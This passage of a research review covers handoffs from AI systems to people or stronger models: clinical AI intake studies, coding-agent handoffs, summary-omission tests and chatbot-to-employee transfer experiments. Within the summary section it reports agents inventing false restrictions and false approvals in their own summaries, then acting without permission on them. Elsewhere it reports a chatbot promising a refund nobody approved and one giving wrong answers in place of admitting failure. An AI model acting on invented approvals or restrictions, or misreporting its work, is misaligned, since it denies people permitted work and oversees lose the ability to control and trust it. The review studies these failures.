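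It then writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that separates what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and examination findings (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the transcript, note and draft message side by side, can edit the note and the message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

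Actors played 60 patients. Each patient had three text consultations: one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note. Experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate group of physicians judged the results.

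| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Record was sufficient for later care | 80% | 53% | 75% |

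An automated rater scored the diagnoses. The comparison with clinicians is also less impressive than it looks, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Physicians normally link their questions to a diagnosis they can discuss with the patient. According to the paper, the study probably underestimates clinicians.

The physicians' review times are more informative about handoffs. A physician with a structured note and the full transcript needed about 60% as much time to review a g-AMIE case as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That time includes editing and deciding as well as catching up, and the baseline comes from a different experiment, so the figure is only a rough measure of r. But it suggests that even a well-organized handoff saves less time than it might seem to. Reviews of g-AMIE's notes also took slightly longer than reviews of the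 clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

Across all three groups, reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. Some edits corrected invented details or directed patients to more urgent care, and many just shortened g-AMIE's text. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%. When clinicians had taken the history, edits improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of cases. Part of this difference may be statistical, since a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better.

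The independent judges approved the reviewer's decision in half of the g-AMIE cases. They thought the case lacked information in 7%, and more often objected to how the reviewer had edited the notes. So the receivers usually had the information they needed but, in the judges' opinion, didn't use it well. In the cost model, this is the receiver's error rate, which a longer handoff summary wouldn't necessarily reduce. The judges may have been too strict, because physicians disagree about what a note should contain and the reviewers had no particular clinic's procedures to follow.

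In interviews, reviewers said they wanted to contact the patient directly. The interface let them approve a message or request another consultation, but they couldn't ask a quick question to settle a doubt.

### AI intake with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* followed 100 patients who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment at a Boston clinic in 2025. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their physician. Another physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. The supervising physician added a remark on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

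AMIE's list contained the eventual diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first suggestion was correct in 56%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the physicians', but rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The physicians could read AMIE's list before the visit, so their diagnoses weren't independent of AMIE's.

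Physicians reported that AMIE's output was useful and helped them prepare. But only 61% of the surveys came back, and the study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether the intake saved time or prevented errors. The live supervision also used a physician's time.

Two patients revealed only in conversation that they wanted help with something other than the reason on their appointment record. The study had to exclude them because their real concerns were pregnancy and mental health. When a resident saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript only to the resident, so the senior physician who had to oversee the final plan depended on a second handover.

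*Towards physician-centered oversight* describes a different arrangement for Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, can take over the chat, and later reviews the transcript and writes the patient's summary. A doctor who follows the chat this closely has little to catch up on, but each conversation takes more of the doctor's attention.

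### What other services can borrow

A fixed format is the easiest part of medical handovers to adopt. Studies in several specialties and countries found that it made handovers more complete, and neither required fields nor an explicit "nothing to do" is specific to medicine. The content of the fields is harder to adapt. Doctors are trained to know how quickly to act when they hear that a patient is seriously ill, but an employee who reads "needs care" on a refund won't know what to do until the shop defines the term. Clinical jargon works because both doctors know it, but an employee may not understand an error code that a chatbot copies from the refund tool.

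Medicine also has an unusually large archive of past records and the summaries that clinicians wrote from them. *OmitEHR* uses these to predict which sentences a new summary should cover, then flags any that are missing. A shop that has never kept handoff summaries would have to create such examples first.

The I-PASS results also depended on training. The residents had about three hours of teaching and practice, and senior doctors gave them feedback on real handovers. A shop that adopted only the handover form would be trying something Starmer and colleagues did not test.

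Restating the case should be at least as useful outside medicine, since an employee has less training than a doctor, but someone has to listen to the restatement, as the doctor handing over the patient does in a hospital. A chatbot could compare the employee's restatement with the full record, although it might miss an error it made in the summary.

The customer could also check the summary. The employee might write, "We've ordered you a replacement, and you were told you'd get a refund as well. Is that right?" This could catch a promise that the summary omits, and confirming a short account is less annoying than telling the story again. The wording needs care, because the customer could take it as confirmation that the refund is coming. The employee should also decide on the next action before replying, since they could repeat a summary without understanding it.

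None of these medical studies tested a restatement to a chatbot or a customer, but we can estimate its value with the cost model. If a restatement cut the employee's error rate from 20% to 15%, it would save $2 on a $40 refund and $20 on a $400 one. A shop could reasonably skip it for small refunds and require it for large ones.

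## Tests of what machine-written handoff summaries omit and invent

Most tests of machine-written handoff summaries pass the work from one language model to another. They measure what a summary contains and how the next model acts on it, not whether a person would understand it. The content also matters when a person takes over, because an employee can restate the damaged-order summary perfectly and still mishandle the case if the summary left out the promise or included an approval that was never given.

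### When a longer record gives a worse result

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a receiver does better with more of the record. It used 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair by running the program's tests. A cheaper, weaker model started each problem, and a stronger one from the same company took over partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

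The files that the weaker model had edited always stayed in place. The stronger model also received the original task and one of these:

- **Full trajectory:** every message, action and result so far, with no notice that a different model had produced them.
- **Sender's summary:** an account written by the weaker model.
- **Receiver's summary:** an account that the stronger model wrote after reading the full trajectory, and then used alone.
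- **No record:** only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task.

The table shows averages over seven handoff points and leaves out tasks that the weaker model finished before the handoff.

| What the stronger model received | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Sender's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
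| Receiver's summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
| No record | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Given the full trajectory, the stronger model recovered less than half of its advantage over the weaker one (47% for Claude and 36% for GPT). It recovered more with no record at all (64% and 84%), and both improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the sender's summary works better than the full trajectory is weaker. The summary did about 2.5 points better for Claude, but the difference for GPT could easily be noise.

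The full trajectory was also expensive for the Claude pair, because each Opus step cost more than twice as much as it did with a summary. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 per task and solved more tasks.

Shorter records looked best on hard tasks, those that would take a person more than an hour. For the Claude pair, passing the sender's summary recovered 74% of the gap, passing no record recovered 72%, and passing the receiver's summary 65%, compared with 47% for the full trajectory. All three shorter forms also cost less than using Opus throughout. These figures come from only about 24 tasks per condition, and Ganz and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

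The researchers suggest that more context hurts because the stronger model may get stuck on the weaker one's wrong turns. They didn't test this directly, but some of their other results fit it. When the stronger model started and the weaker one finished, the full trajectory helped. The weaker Claude model recovered 50% of the gap with it and 28% without it, and the weaker GPT model recovered 79% with it and 53% without it. The quality of the earlier work seems to matter more than its length. Length probably doesn't explain the reversal, at least for GPT, since the two GPT models took a similar number of steps when they worked alone.

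Telling Opus, the stronger model, that a different model had produced the record raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%. This suggests that little of the harm comes from Opus treating the record as its own work and relying on it too much. Some of the harm probably comes from the edited files, because Opus's success rate was about seven percentage points lower with those files and no record than with clean files.

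KC and Budathoki used the same benchmark and found that context helped. Receivers that got the full trajectory as well as the files solved 6–15 percentage points more tasks than those that got only the files, and needed 57–59% fewer actions and observations. Notes reduced the number of actions and observations by 20–46%, and free-form notes did about as well as structured ones. However, all of their models were similar in size, so the receivers weren't inheriting work from a much weaker model. The prompt also told receivers to treat the handoff as historical evidence and check it against the files. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

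Neither study tested handoffs to humans. An employee who takes over from a chatbot that misread the refund policy is in much the same position as Opus taking over from Haiku. People can also follow a plausible but wrong account, as some of the web-agent users did. But an employee can skip most of a record and knows from the start that someone else produced it.

A bigger difference is that a coding agent can delete the earlier edits and start again, but the shop can't, because the replacement is on order and the customer remembers the promise. Ganz and colleagues also ran a test closer to customer service, using 535 conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. When the stronger Claude model took over with the full conversation, it recovered 86% of its advantage. That design favours the receiver, because it is the first to see the complete request, and the researchers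 didn't try shorter records. The test is still a reason not to apply the coding result directly to a chat in which the customer asked for money back only in the second message.

Employees probably need the chatbot's evidence more than its reasoning. The summary should include what the customer asked for, what the refund tool returned and what the chatbot promised. The chatbot's theory about why the tool failed can stay in the full record.

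### Facts without the limits on their use

Suppose the customer also says the item is a surprise present and asks the shop not to phone the house. If the summary kept the phone number but left out that request, the employee who took over might call and spoil the surprise.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries preserve limits like this. They wrote 36 short scenarios in areas such as scheduling, customer support and medical administration. Each scenario contained facts that the next model needed, and the scenarios averaged two limits each. The limits stated who could know something, what to leave out of a report, how certain a claim was, or who a piece of private information belonged to.

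Three models summarized the scenarios under five conditions, then again under two strict caps on word count. Another model scored each of the scenarios' limits as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or missing (0) in the summary. Its scores agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample. The table gives the average score for these limits.

| How the model had to write the summary | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
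|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Free text, kept short | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep limits | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Template separating facts from context | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Typed fields | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| At most 40 words | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| At most 25 words | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The facts scored about 0.96 or higher in every row. At 25 words, 25% to 39% of the limits had disappeared completely, while none of the facts had.

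The high scores in the first five rows are less reassuring than they look, because the original transcripts averaged only 29 words and the average summary under each of the five conditions was at least as long as the transcript. Real chats are much longer, so their summaries have to leave things out. When Wang and colleagues ran the same measurement on 493 records that other researchers had written, the score for limits fell to 0.28 under compression.

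Summaries preserved statements of uncertainty especially poorly. At 25 words, these statements scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, compared with about 0.81 for limits on who could know something. In the case of the damaged order, a summary that dropped the word "unconfirmed" would report a refund as failed when it may already have gone through.

Typed fields are slots with a fixed meaning, such as one for facts and one for limits. They scored lower than free text with two of the three models, so a form doesn't guarantee that a model will fill it in properly.

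The wording of a limit made a much larger difference in another experiment. A model received a handoff containing a private fact, then wrote something for an audience that shouldn't learn it. The researchers varied only the limit attached to the fact and ran 48 cases for each version.

| Limit attached to the private fact | GPT-5-mini: leaks | DeepSeek-R1-32B: leaks | Qwen3-32B: leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
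| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose", naming the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover the exact phrase and listed variants. A second detector that also covered paraphrases found more leaks, but the big drop came at the same place. "Use discretion" gives the receiver no instruction to follow. An employee might work out its meaning from experience, but "don't phone the house" is no harder to write than "sensitive contact details".

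Wang and colleagues then built typed fields by hand, with a correct list of permitted audiences for every fact. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the lists, leaks returned to 44 and 38, the same as with no limit. With errors in 10% of the labels, each model leaked four times. The protection therefore came from correct entries, and the experiment didn't show that a model could produce them. A clear sentence did nearly as well as the correct fields.

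Giving the receiver the whole transcript did not prevent leaks. When a single model read the original transcript, including the limits, GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. In a comparable test where the handoff stated a limit explicitly, GPT-5-mini leaked in two cases and DeepSeek in one. A limit probably works better when it appears next to the fact it governs.

### Approvals and restrictions that nobody gave

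A summary can also contain rules that were never in the record. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied agents that run out of room for their history, write themselves a summary, lose most of the earlier record and continue from the summary. Chu gave agents synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of which actions were allowed, were forbidden or needed approval. Comparing a summary with the ledger shows whether the agent wrote a false approval ("the rename is approved") or a false restriction ("publishing needs approval").

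On fresh tasks, false restrictions appeared in 1.2% of summaries by the small open model Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 judged only the summaries that a simple rule-based program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Humans who checked 60 items agreed only moderately with the AI judges and found more false statements.

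Larger models were not clearly better. gpt-oss-120b wrote false approvals in 0.2% of its summaries, and Qwen3-235B did so in 0.9%. Kimi K2.6, the largest model in the study, wrote none in 1,130 summaries. None of these models is a commercial service agent, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a shop would see false approvals.

Chu used a replay test to find out whether a false statement in a summary changes what the agent does next. The test restores the task to the moment of the summary and runs the next stage four times with the original text, then four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. If the false statements matter, the agent should stop asking for approval when a false restriction is removed, and stop acting without permission when a false approval is removed.

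| What the agent did | With the original summary | With the false sentences removed | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for approval, development tasks | 251 of 256 runs | 151 of 256 | Exploratory |
| Asked for approval, new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | Planned in advance; p = 0.58 |
| Asked for approval, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | Planned after the null result; p = 0.027 |
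| Asked for approval, later check | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | Planned in advance; p = 0.11 |
| Acted without permission, two replays pooled | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | Post hoc; p = 0.002 |
| Acted without permission, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | Secondary; p = 0.63 |

The evidence on false restrictions is weak. The large effect on the development tasks came mostly from three report-writing templates, and the main planned test didn't reproduce it. The follow-up result depends heavily on Qwen3-8B, and leaving out either of two task templates for that model raises p to 0.096. Chu reports these weaknesses and doesn't count the follow-up as a replication.

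False approvals look more dangerous, but that result is post hoc and the later set showed a smaller effect. How they arose is worrying for customer service. Of 42 false approvals on new tasks, 18 followed an approval that someone had withdrawn, and the summary mentioned the withdrawal in only five of those cases. Another 21 followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything. The chatbot's refund promise is a remark of this kind. A summary could easily turn "the chatbot said the customer would get a refund" into "refund approved", leaving the employee no reason to check the policy.

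Agents that received the full history instead of a summary acted without permission in none of the 120 pooled runs and in 4 of the 48 later ones. In the study by Ganz and colleagues, by contrast, the full record made results worse, but the two studies measured different things. A coding agent may repair software better without a weaker model's reasoning, but it can't know that an approval was withdrawn unless it is told.

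Removing an error from a summary worked better than adding the correct information. When Chu planted a false approval in clean summaries, the agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. They still took it in 42 when the correct permissions were added at the end, but only once when neutral filler replaced the false sentence. A business that finds a wrong line in a summary should therefore correct it rather than add a note below it. Human readers might notice the contradiction and ask about it, but a busy employee might read only the first version.

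When a summary stated a false restriction, deleting the sentence did little, and correcting it helped more. On the new tasks, replacing the false sentence with the true permission reduced requests for approval from 126 to 43 of 148 runs. Many of these restrictions arose after the agent asked to publish to the wrong place and was refused, and the agent still didn't know the right place when the false sentence was deleted.

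Adding a heading for approvals didn't solve the problem either. In an exploratory test, Qwen3-8B wrote false restrictions in 5.9% of summaries when the prompt included an "Approvals" heading, compared with about 7.4% under the usual prompt.

The best-supported remedy was a change to the agent's instructions. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original prompt with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. False restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Chu had planned both tests in advance, and neither result is plausibly due to chance. Agents still asked about as often for approvals they did need. The new sentence is safe only where every approval rule is written down. Otherwise, the chatbot could fail to ask for approval when it should.

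### A worked handoff summary

The table applies these findings to the damaged order, with the surprise present included. The last column names the closest evidence for each field.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An undamaged item. Since the second message, also money back. | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: a small test with people |
| Verified facts | Identity: confirmed. Order: paid and delivered. | Yamashita and Higashinaka: operators chose this format themselves |
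| Completed actions | Replacement ordered. One refund call sent, which returned an error. | KC and Budathoki: notes saved other models work |
| Promises | The chatbot promised a refund. Nobody with authority has approved it. | **Judgement alone** |
| Limits | Don't send the refund again before checking the payment (refund procedure). Don't phone the house (customer's request). | Wang and colleagues: tests with models |
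| Open questions | Did the money move? Does policy allow a refund as well as a replacement? | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: a small test with people |
| Reason for stopping | The refund tool returned an error. | **Judgement alone** |
| Last exchanges | The last five messages, word for word, ending with "so when will I get it?" | Yamashita and Higashinaka: an experiment with people |
| Full record | A link to the whole chat and the tool's log. | Chu: a post hoc result with models |

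Including the last exchanges in a handoff has the strongest support, because adding even the final message to a summary greatly reduced receivers' errors in casual chat. Including the goal and the open questions has weaker support, which comes from a similar specification that people used to judge a web agent's answers. As for including verified facts, the operators' key-value notes show only that people found the format convenient.

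No test directly supports the promises field, but Chu's results suggest how to fill it in. The entry should name who made the promise and state whether anyone approved it, so that nobody mistakes a promise for an approval. For the same reason, each limit is listed with its source. An employee who sees "refund procedure" can look up the rule, while a limit with no source may be one the chatbot made up.

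A common recommendation is to include the agent's reason for stopping in the handoff summary, which takes little effort but has very little evidence behind it. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) built a monitor that checks an agent for repetition, excessive complexity and delays. When it predicts a failure, it passes the user the original request, the partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of why the agent stopped. The monitor logged only three handoffs in 517 runs, and Xu didn't test whether the explanation helped anyone continue the task.

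A link to the full record is probably better than pasting it in. Employees can check a withdrawn approval or an ambiguous sentence without reading every failed attempt. *ESAA-Conversational* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a tool that works this way for coding agents. The tool keeps a log that nobody edits, produces a short handoff file from it, and lets the next agent request the part of the log it needs. The only evaluation is the author's account of using the tool to build itself. For a computer-use agent, the link could open a visual replay instead of a text log.

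The table has more fields than an employee can read in a few seconds, but a strict word cap would be risky because limits and doubts disappeared quickly at 25 words. It would be safer to cut verified facts that the employee can see elsewhere on the screen. As with I-PASS, the form alone may not be enough to reduce errors.

Software can fill in some fields without a language model. KC and Budathoki's software filled in some of theirs directly from the logs, such as which files had changed and which check had run last. The shop's software could likewise take the completed actions from the order system and copy the last exchanges from the chat, which would give the model fewer chances to invent something. The model would still have to work out the promise from the conversation, so if a person can check only one line of each summary, it should be the promise.

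## Experiments on customers passed from a chatbot to a person

A good handoff summary saves the employee time, but the customer still has to go through the transfer. The customer with the damaged order has already spent several minutes with the chatbot, then waits in a queue without knowing whether the employee will know about the promised refund. Service operations researchers call this arrangement a gatekeeper process. A gatekeeper, such as a chatbot or a nurse who sees patients before the doctor, tries to deal with the request first, and the customer moves on to an expert if that fails. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, tested how willing people are to start with a gatekeeper when they could go straight to the expert.

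### When trying the chatbot first saves time

Suppose the shop lets customers choose between the chatbot and an employee. A customer who goes straight to an employee waits six minutes in the queue and is helped in four, for a total of ten. The chatbot answers at once and takes three minutes. If it succeeds with probability p, a customer who tries it first spends 3 + (1 − p) × 10 minutes on average, which is less than ten whenever p is above 30%.

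This calculation assumes that the employee needs the same four minutes whether or not a chatbot has tried first, and that the customer joins the back of the queue when the chatbot fails. The table shows what happens if either assumption changes.

| What happens after the chatbot fails | Expected minutes | Chatbot first is faster when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The customer joins the back of the queue | 3 + (1 − p) × 10 | 30% |
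| The same, and the employee needs two more minutes to catch up | 3 + (1 − p) × 12 | 42% |
| The customer has kept a place in the queue since starting the chat | 3 + (1 − p) × 7 | 0% |

With a success rate of 40%, the chatbot saves the average customer a minute in the first row but wastes 12 seconds in the second. Reconstruction time affects customers as well as the shop, and here it determines whether they should use the chatbot. A 40% success rate is a fair assumption for the period, since people Kagan and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023 said chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of their requests, though newer chatbots may do better.

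In the last row, the customer loses no time even if the chatbot always fails, because the three minutes of chat count towards the six-minute queue. This is true only if the employee has nothing extra to catch up on.

Averages also don't show how much individual times vary. In the first row, with the same 40% success rate, four customers in ten finish in three minutes and the other six take 13. A customer with exactly ten minutes to spare might sensibly choose the employee, even though the chatbot is faster on average.

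### Choices that cost participants their own time

Kagan and colleagues gave people in the United States a similar choice, with waits of seconds instead of minutes. One channel had a queue followed by a person who always solved the problem. The other started immediately with a chatbot that had a known chance of failing, and if it failed, the customer joined a queue for a person. In the basic short version, every stage lasted 20 seconds. The direct route therefore took 40 seconds, and the chatbot route took 20 + (1 − p) × 40 seconds on average, where p is the chatbot's success rate. The two routes took equal time on average when p was 50%.

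Each participant made 33 choices in three sets of 11, and each set varied one feature of the chatbot route.

| What varied | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's success rate | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| Time with the chatbot | 10 to 30 seconds | 20 to 60 seconds |
| Wait for a person after the chatbot fails | 0 to 40 seconds | 0 to 80 seconds |

A computer then picked one choice from each set, and the participants had to sit through the stages they had chosen before they could leave with their payment. The payment for this task was fixed, so a slow choice took more of their time but did not reduce their payment. Payments averaged $6.65 for an 18-minute session in the short version and $8.14 for 23 minutes in the long one.

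The first experiment recruited 771 people, of whom 597 passed the checks on comprehension and consistency. They chose the chatbot more often when it was quicker, when it was more reliable, and when the wait after a failure was shorter. When the chatbot route was faster on average, anyone who only wanted to save time would have chosen it, but 10% to 70% of participants did not.

### Dislike of transfers and dislike of algorithms

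People could avoid the chatbot route because they dislike chatbots, being passed on, or not knowing how long it will take. To separate these reasons, Kagan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the choice.

| Version | What participants chose between | What could put them off the two-stage route |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Two unnamed channels; the two-stage one always ran both stages | The transfer |
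| Uncertain | Two unnamed channels; the second stage followed only if the first failed | The transfer and the risk |
| Labelled | "Live Agent" and "Chatbot", with the same odds | The transfer, the risk and the algorithm |

In the fixed version, which had no uncertainty and no mention of a chatbot, people who only wanted to save time would have chosen the two-stage route in 5.5 of 11 choices. Participants chose it in 4.47 with short waits and 4.32 with long ones. The preprint lists these averages under the one-stage channel, which must be a mistake, because it would mean that people preferred the two-stage route. Adding uncertainty lowered the share significantly further. Kagan and colleagues call the shortfall in the fixed version transfer aversion, the further drop under uncertainty risk aversion, and the two together gatekeeper aversion.

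Some of the transfer aversion measured in the study may have been boredom with pressing a key. Participants had to keep pressing a key during the service stages, but only waited while in the queue. In two of the three sets of the short fixed version, the two-stage route involved about ten more seconds of key-pressing than the direct route when their total times were equal, according to the lists of waiting times published with the study. The model that Kagan and colleagues later fitted to choices in the labelled versions suggests that people mind a second of service about a quarter more than a second in the queue.

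Telling participants that one channel was a chatbot made much less difference, lowering its share by 0 to 10 percentage points. With short waits, the effect was close to zero. With long waits, it was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.046), which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, so the evidence for an effect with long waits is weak.

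Two preliminary tests also found no general dislike of chatbots. In one, 113 people interacted with a chatbot and a person for 20 seconds each, then picked one for another 40 seconds, and 56 picked the person. In the other, 100 people chose between two gatekeeper processes that differed only in whether the first stage looked like a chatbot or a person, and 49 picked the person.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Castelo and colleagues that customers rated service from a bot lower than service from a person even when the quality was identical. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers even when they work as well* (2023), the customers believed that the company had automated the service for its own benefit. Both findings could be right, because Castelo and colleagues asked how people felt about a service, while Kagan and colleagues observed which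 route people took. The key-pressing tasks also involved no company that might be saving money at the participants' expense.

Another experiment made the contrast between person and machine more vivid. In one version, research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses played the employees in a live chat. In the other, participants held down a button while the person served them but pressed keys for the chatbot. The chatbot's share was 7 percentage points lower in the first version and 10 points lower in the second than in the labelled version of the first experiment. This experiment used only short waits, and the researchers recruited its 177 participants separately from the comparison group, so differences between the groups may have contributed. The results still suggest that people prefer a real person more strongly than experiments with on-screen labels show.

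The published version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, keeps these main conclusions. According to its abstract, reluctance to enter a gatekeeper process is a key reason people underuse chatbots, and aversion to algorithms can amplify that reluctance. For the shop, making the chatbot seem more human is therefore unlikely to help much if customers still expect it to pass them on. A chatbot that resolves more requests would address the larger problem, as long as it still escalates the cases it should.

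### Remedies before and after the chatbot fails

The published version's abstract no longer mentions remedies. It describes a worked case about how much to invest in technology and staff, and warns that companies that ignore customers' reluctance may make expensive mistakes. The evidence on remedies therefore comes from the preprint and is best treated as provisional.

For the second experiment, Kagan and colleagues recruited 539 new people, of whom 427 passed the checks, and compared them with the labelled group from the first. They tested two changes in presentation while keeping the waiting times and the odds the same.

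The first was whether the chatbot admitted when it couldn't solve a problem. It did in the labelled version, but in the new version it always offered a solution, which was sometimes wrong. With short waits, people chose the honest chatbot significantly more often, by five to ten percentage points where it was the faster route. With long waits, honesty made no detectable difference.

The second change was to show the average total time for each route. This raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but had no significant effect when they were short. A shop could easily do this, but the chatbot's average would have to include the extra time for customers it passes to a person. "Usually answers in three minutes" would be misleading if six in ten customers then needed another ten minutes.

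The wait for a person after the chatbot failed was one of the features that varied between choices, not a separate treatment. Participants chose the chatbot more often when this wait was shorter. Kagan and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate what a company could save. They fitted a model of how much people mind each part of the process, used it to predict which route customers would take, and calculated how many staff the company would need to keep waits at the promised length.

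In the fitted model, time spent after a failed chatbot weighs about 1.23 times as much as the same time on the direct route. This ratio fell to about 1.15 when people saw the average times. A second with the chatbot weighed almost exactly as much as a second with a person, which again suggests that the chatbot's failure matters more than the fact that it is a machine. With these weights, the chatbot in the 20-second example must succeed about 64% of the time for the average participant to be indifferent between the routes, compared with 50% if only time mattered.

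In the simulation, customers the chatbot had failed to help waited 10% less in the queue than customers who went straight to a person. The shorter wait alone cut staffing costs by up to 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. Combining it with honesty and the display of average times saved up to 19.7%. Costs fell because customers who would otherwise have gone straight to an employee tried the chatbot first. The savings were largest at intermediate queue lengths, because customers go straight to a person anyway when there is hardly any queue and already try the chatbot when the queue is very long.

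These percentages are probably optimistic for cases like the damaged order, because the simulated employee spends as long on a case after the chatbot fails as without a chatbot. If catching up adds two minutes to a four-minute case, some of the saving is lost. A priority rule would also make customers who choose an employee from the start wait longer. They might reasonably object if they knew their problem was too complicated for the chatbot.

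The experiments don't measure how much customers mind repeating themselves, because participants had no real problem to explain. Kagan and colleagues list the smoothness of the transition among the things they left out. Their method could be extended to measure the effect of repetition. After a failed chatbot stage, half the participants could retype details they had already entered, while the others spent the same number of seconds on a different typing task. If both groups knew this in advance, any difference in how often they chose the chatbot would show how much they dislike repetition, apart from the time it takes.

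The test of honesty is the closest to an experiment on how to announce a transfer, because it compares a chatbot that admits it can't help with one that gives a wrong answer. But it measured whether people would choose the chatbot, not how they felt on reaching an employee. In the damaged-order case, an honest announcement would also have to cover the refund. "I can't complete this, and a colleague needs to check whether we can refund you" prepares the customer for a possible refusal, while "I'm passing you to a colleague who will finish your refund" makes the employee's job harder by promising a refund that may be refused.

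### Fast replies after a failed chatbot

A field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas suggests that once a customer reaches an employee, a quick reply isn't always the best way to make up for the delay. They studied 256,934 customer-service chats involving 138 employees at a company that sells subscriptions, from December 2020 to November 2021. Some of the chats came after a chatbot had failed to understand the customer. An AI tool suggested replies, which the employees could send, change or ignore.

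The experiment randomised when each employee got access to the suggestions. The first group got them in January 2021, and everyone had them by the end. This staggered start lets researchers compare employees who already had the suggestions with those who didn't yet, according to Zhang and Narayandas's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. An employee's experience, workload and usual reply time did not predict when they got access, and the company didn't start sending them easier customers afterwards.

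The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that employees replied 22% faster with the suggestions. They also sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions. The tone of customers' last messages improved by 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, after adjusting for the tone of their first messages. The gains were smaller when Zhang and Narayandas estimated the effect separately for each group of employees and averaged the results, with replies about 16% faster and tone improving by 0.28 points.

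Customers who complained repeatedly about the same problem got faster replies, but their mood barely improved. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new warehouse. The AI tool could help the employee identify the cause, and the company offered credits, but the customer said this was "not a solution". Similarly, a prompt and sympathetic message about the damaged order won't help much if nobody finds out whether the refund went through.

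According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, customers whom a chatbot had just failed suspected that they were still talking to a bot when an employee with AI suggestions replied very quickly. Longer delays were associated with better sentiment in these chats. The finding is plausible because a long, fluent answer that arrives within seconds looks more like software than a person typing. The customer has also just learned that the software doesn't understand the problem, so a second bot would seem like a waste of time.

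The institute writes as if the delay itself improved customers' mood, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the suggestions. The randomisation checks concern the date on which employees got the tool, not how long customers waited for a reply, and the institute's account doesn't mention random delays. It is therefore safest to treat the finding on delay as a correlation. The randomised start dates can show whether the tool helped less after a chatbot failure, but not whether speed was the reason, because the tool also changed what employees wrote.

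Zhang and Narayandas found that after a chatbot failure, the share of the AI tool's suggestions that employees used word for word was 1.8 percentage points lower. They suggest that employees may have lost confidence in the tool after seeing the chatbot fail, or may have guessed that the customer wouldn't want more machine-written text. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, employees probably wrote some of the slower replies themselves, and customers may have liked those replies better for that reason.

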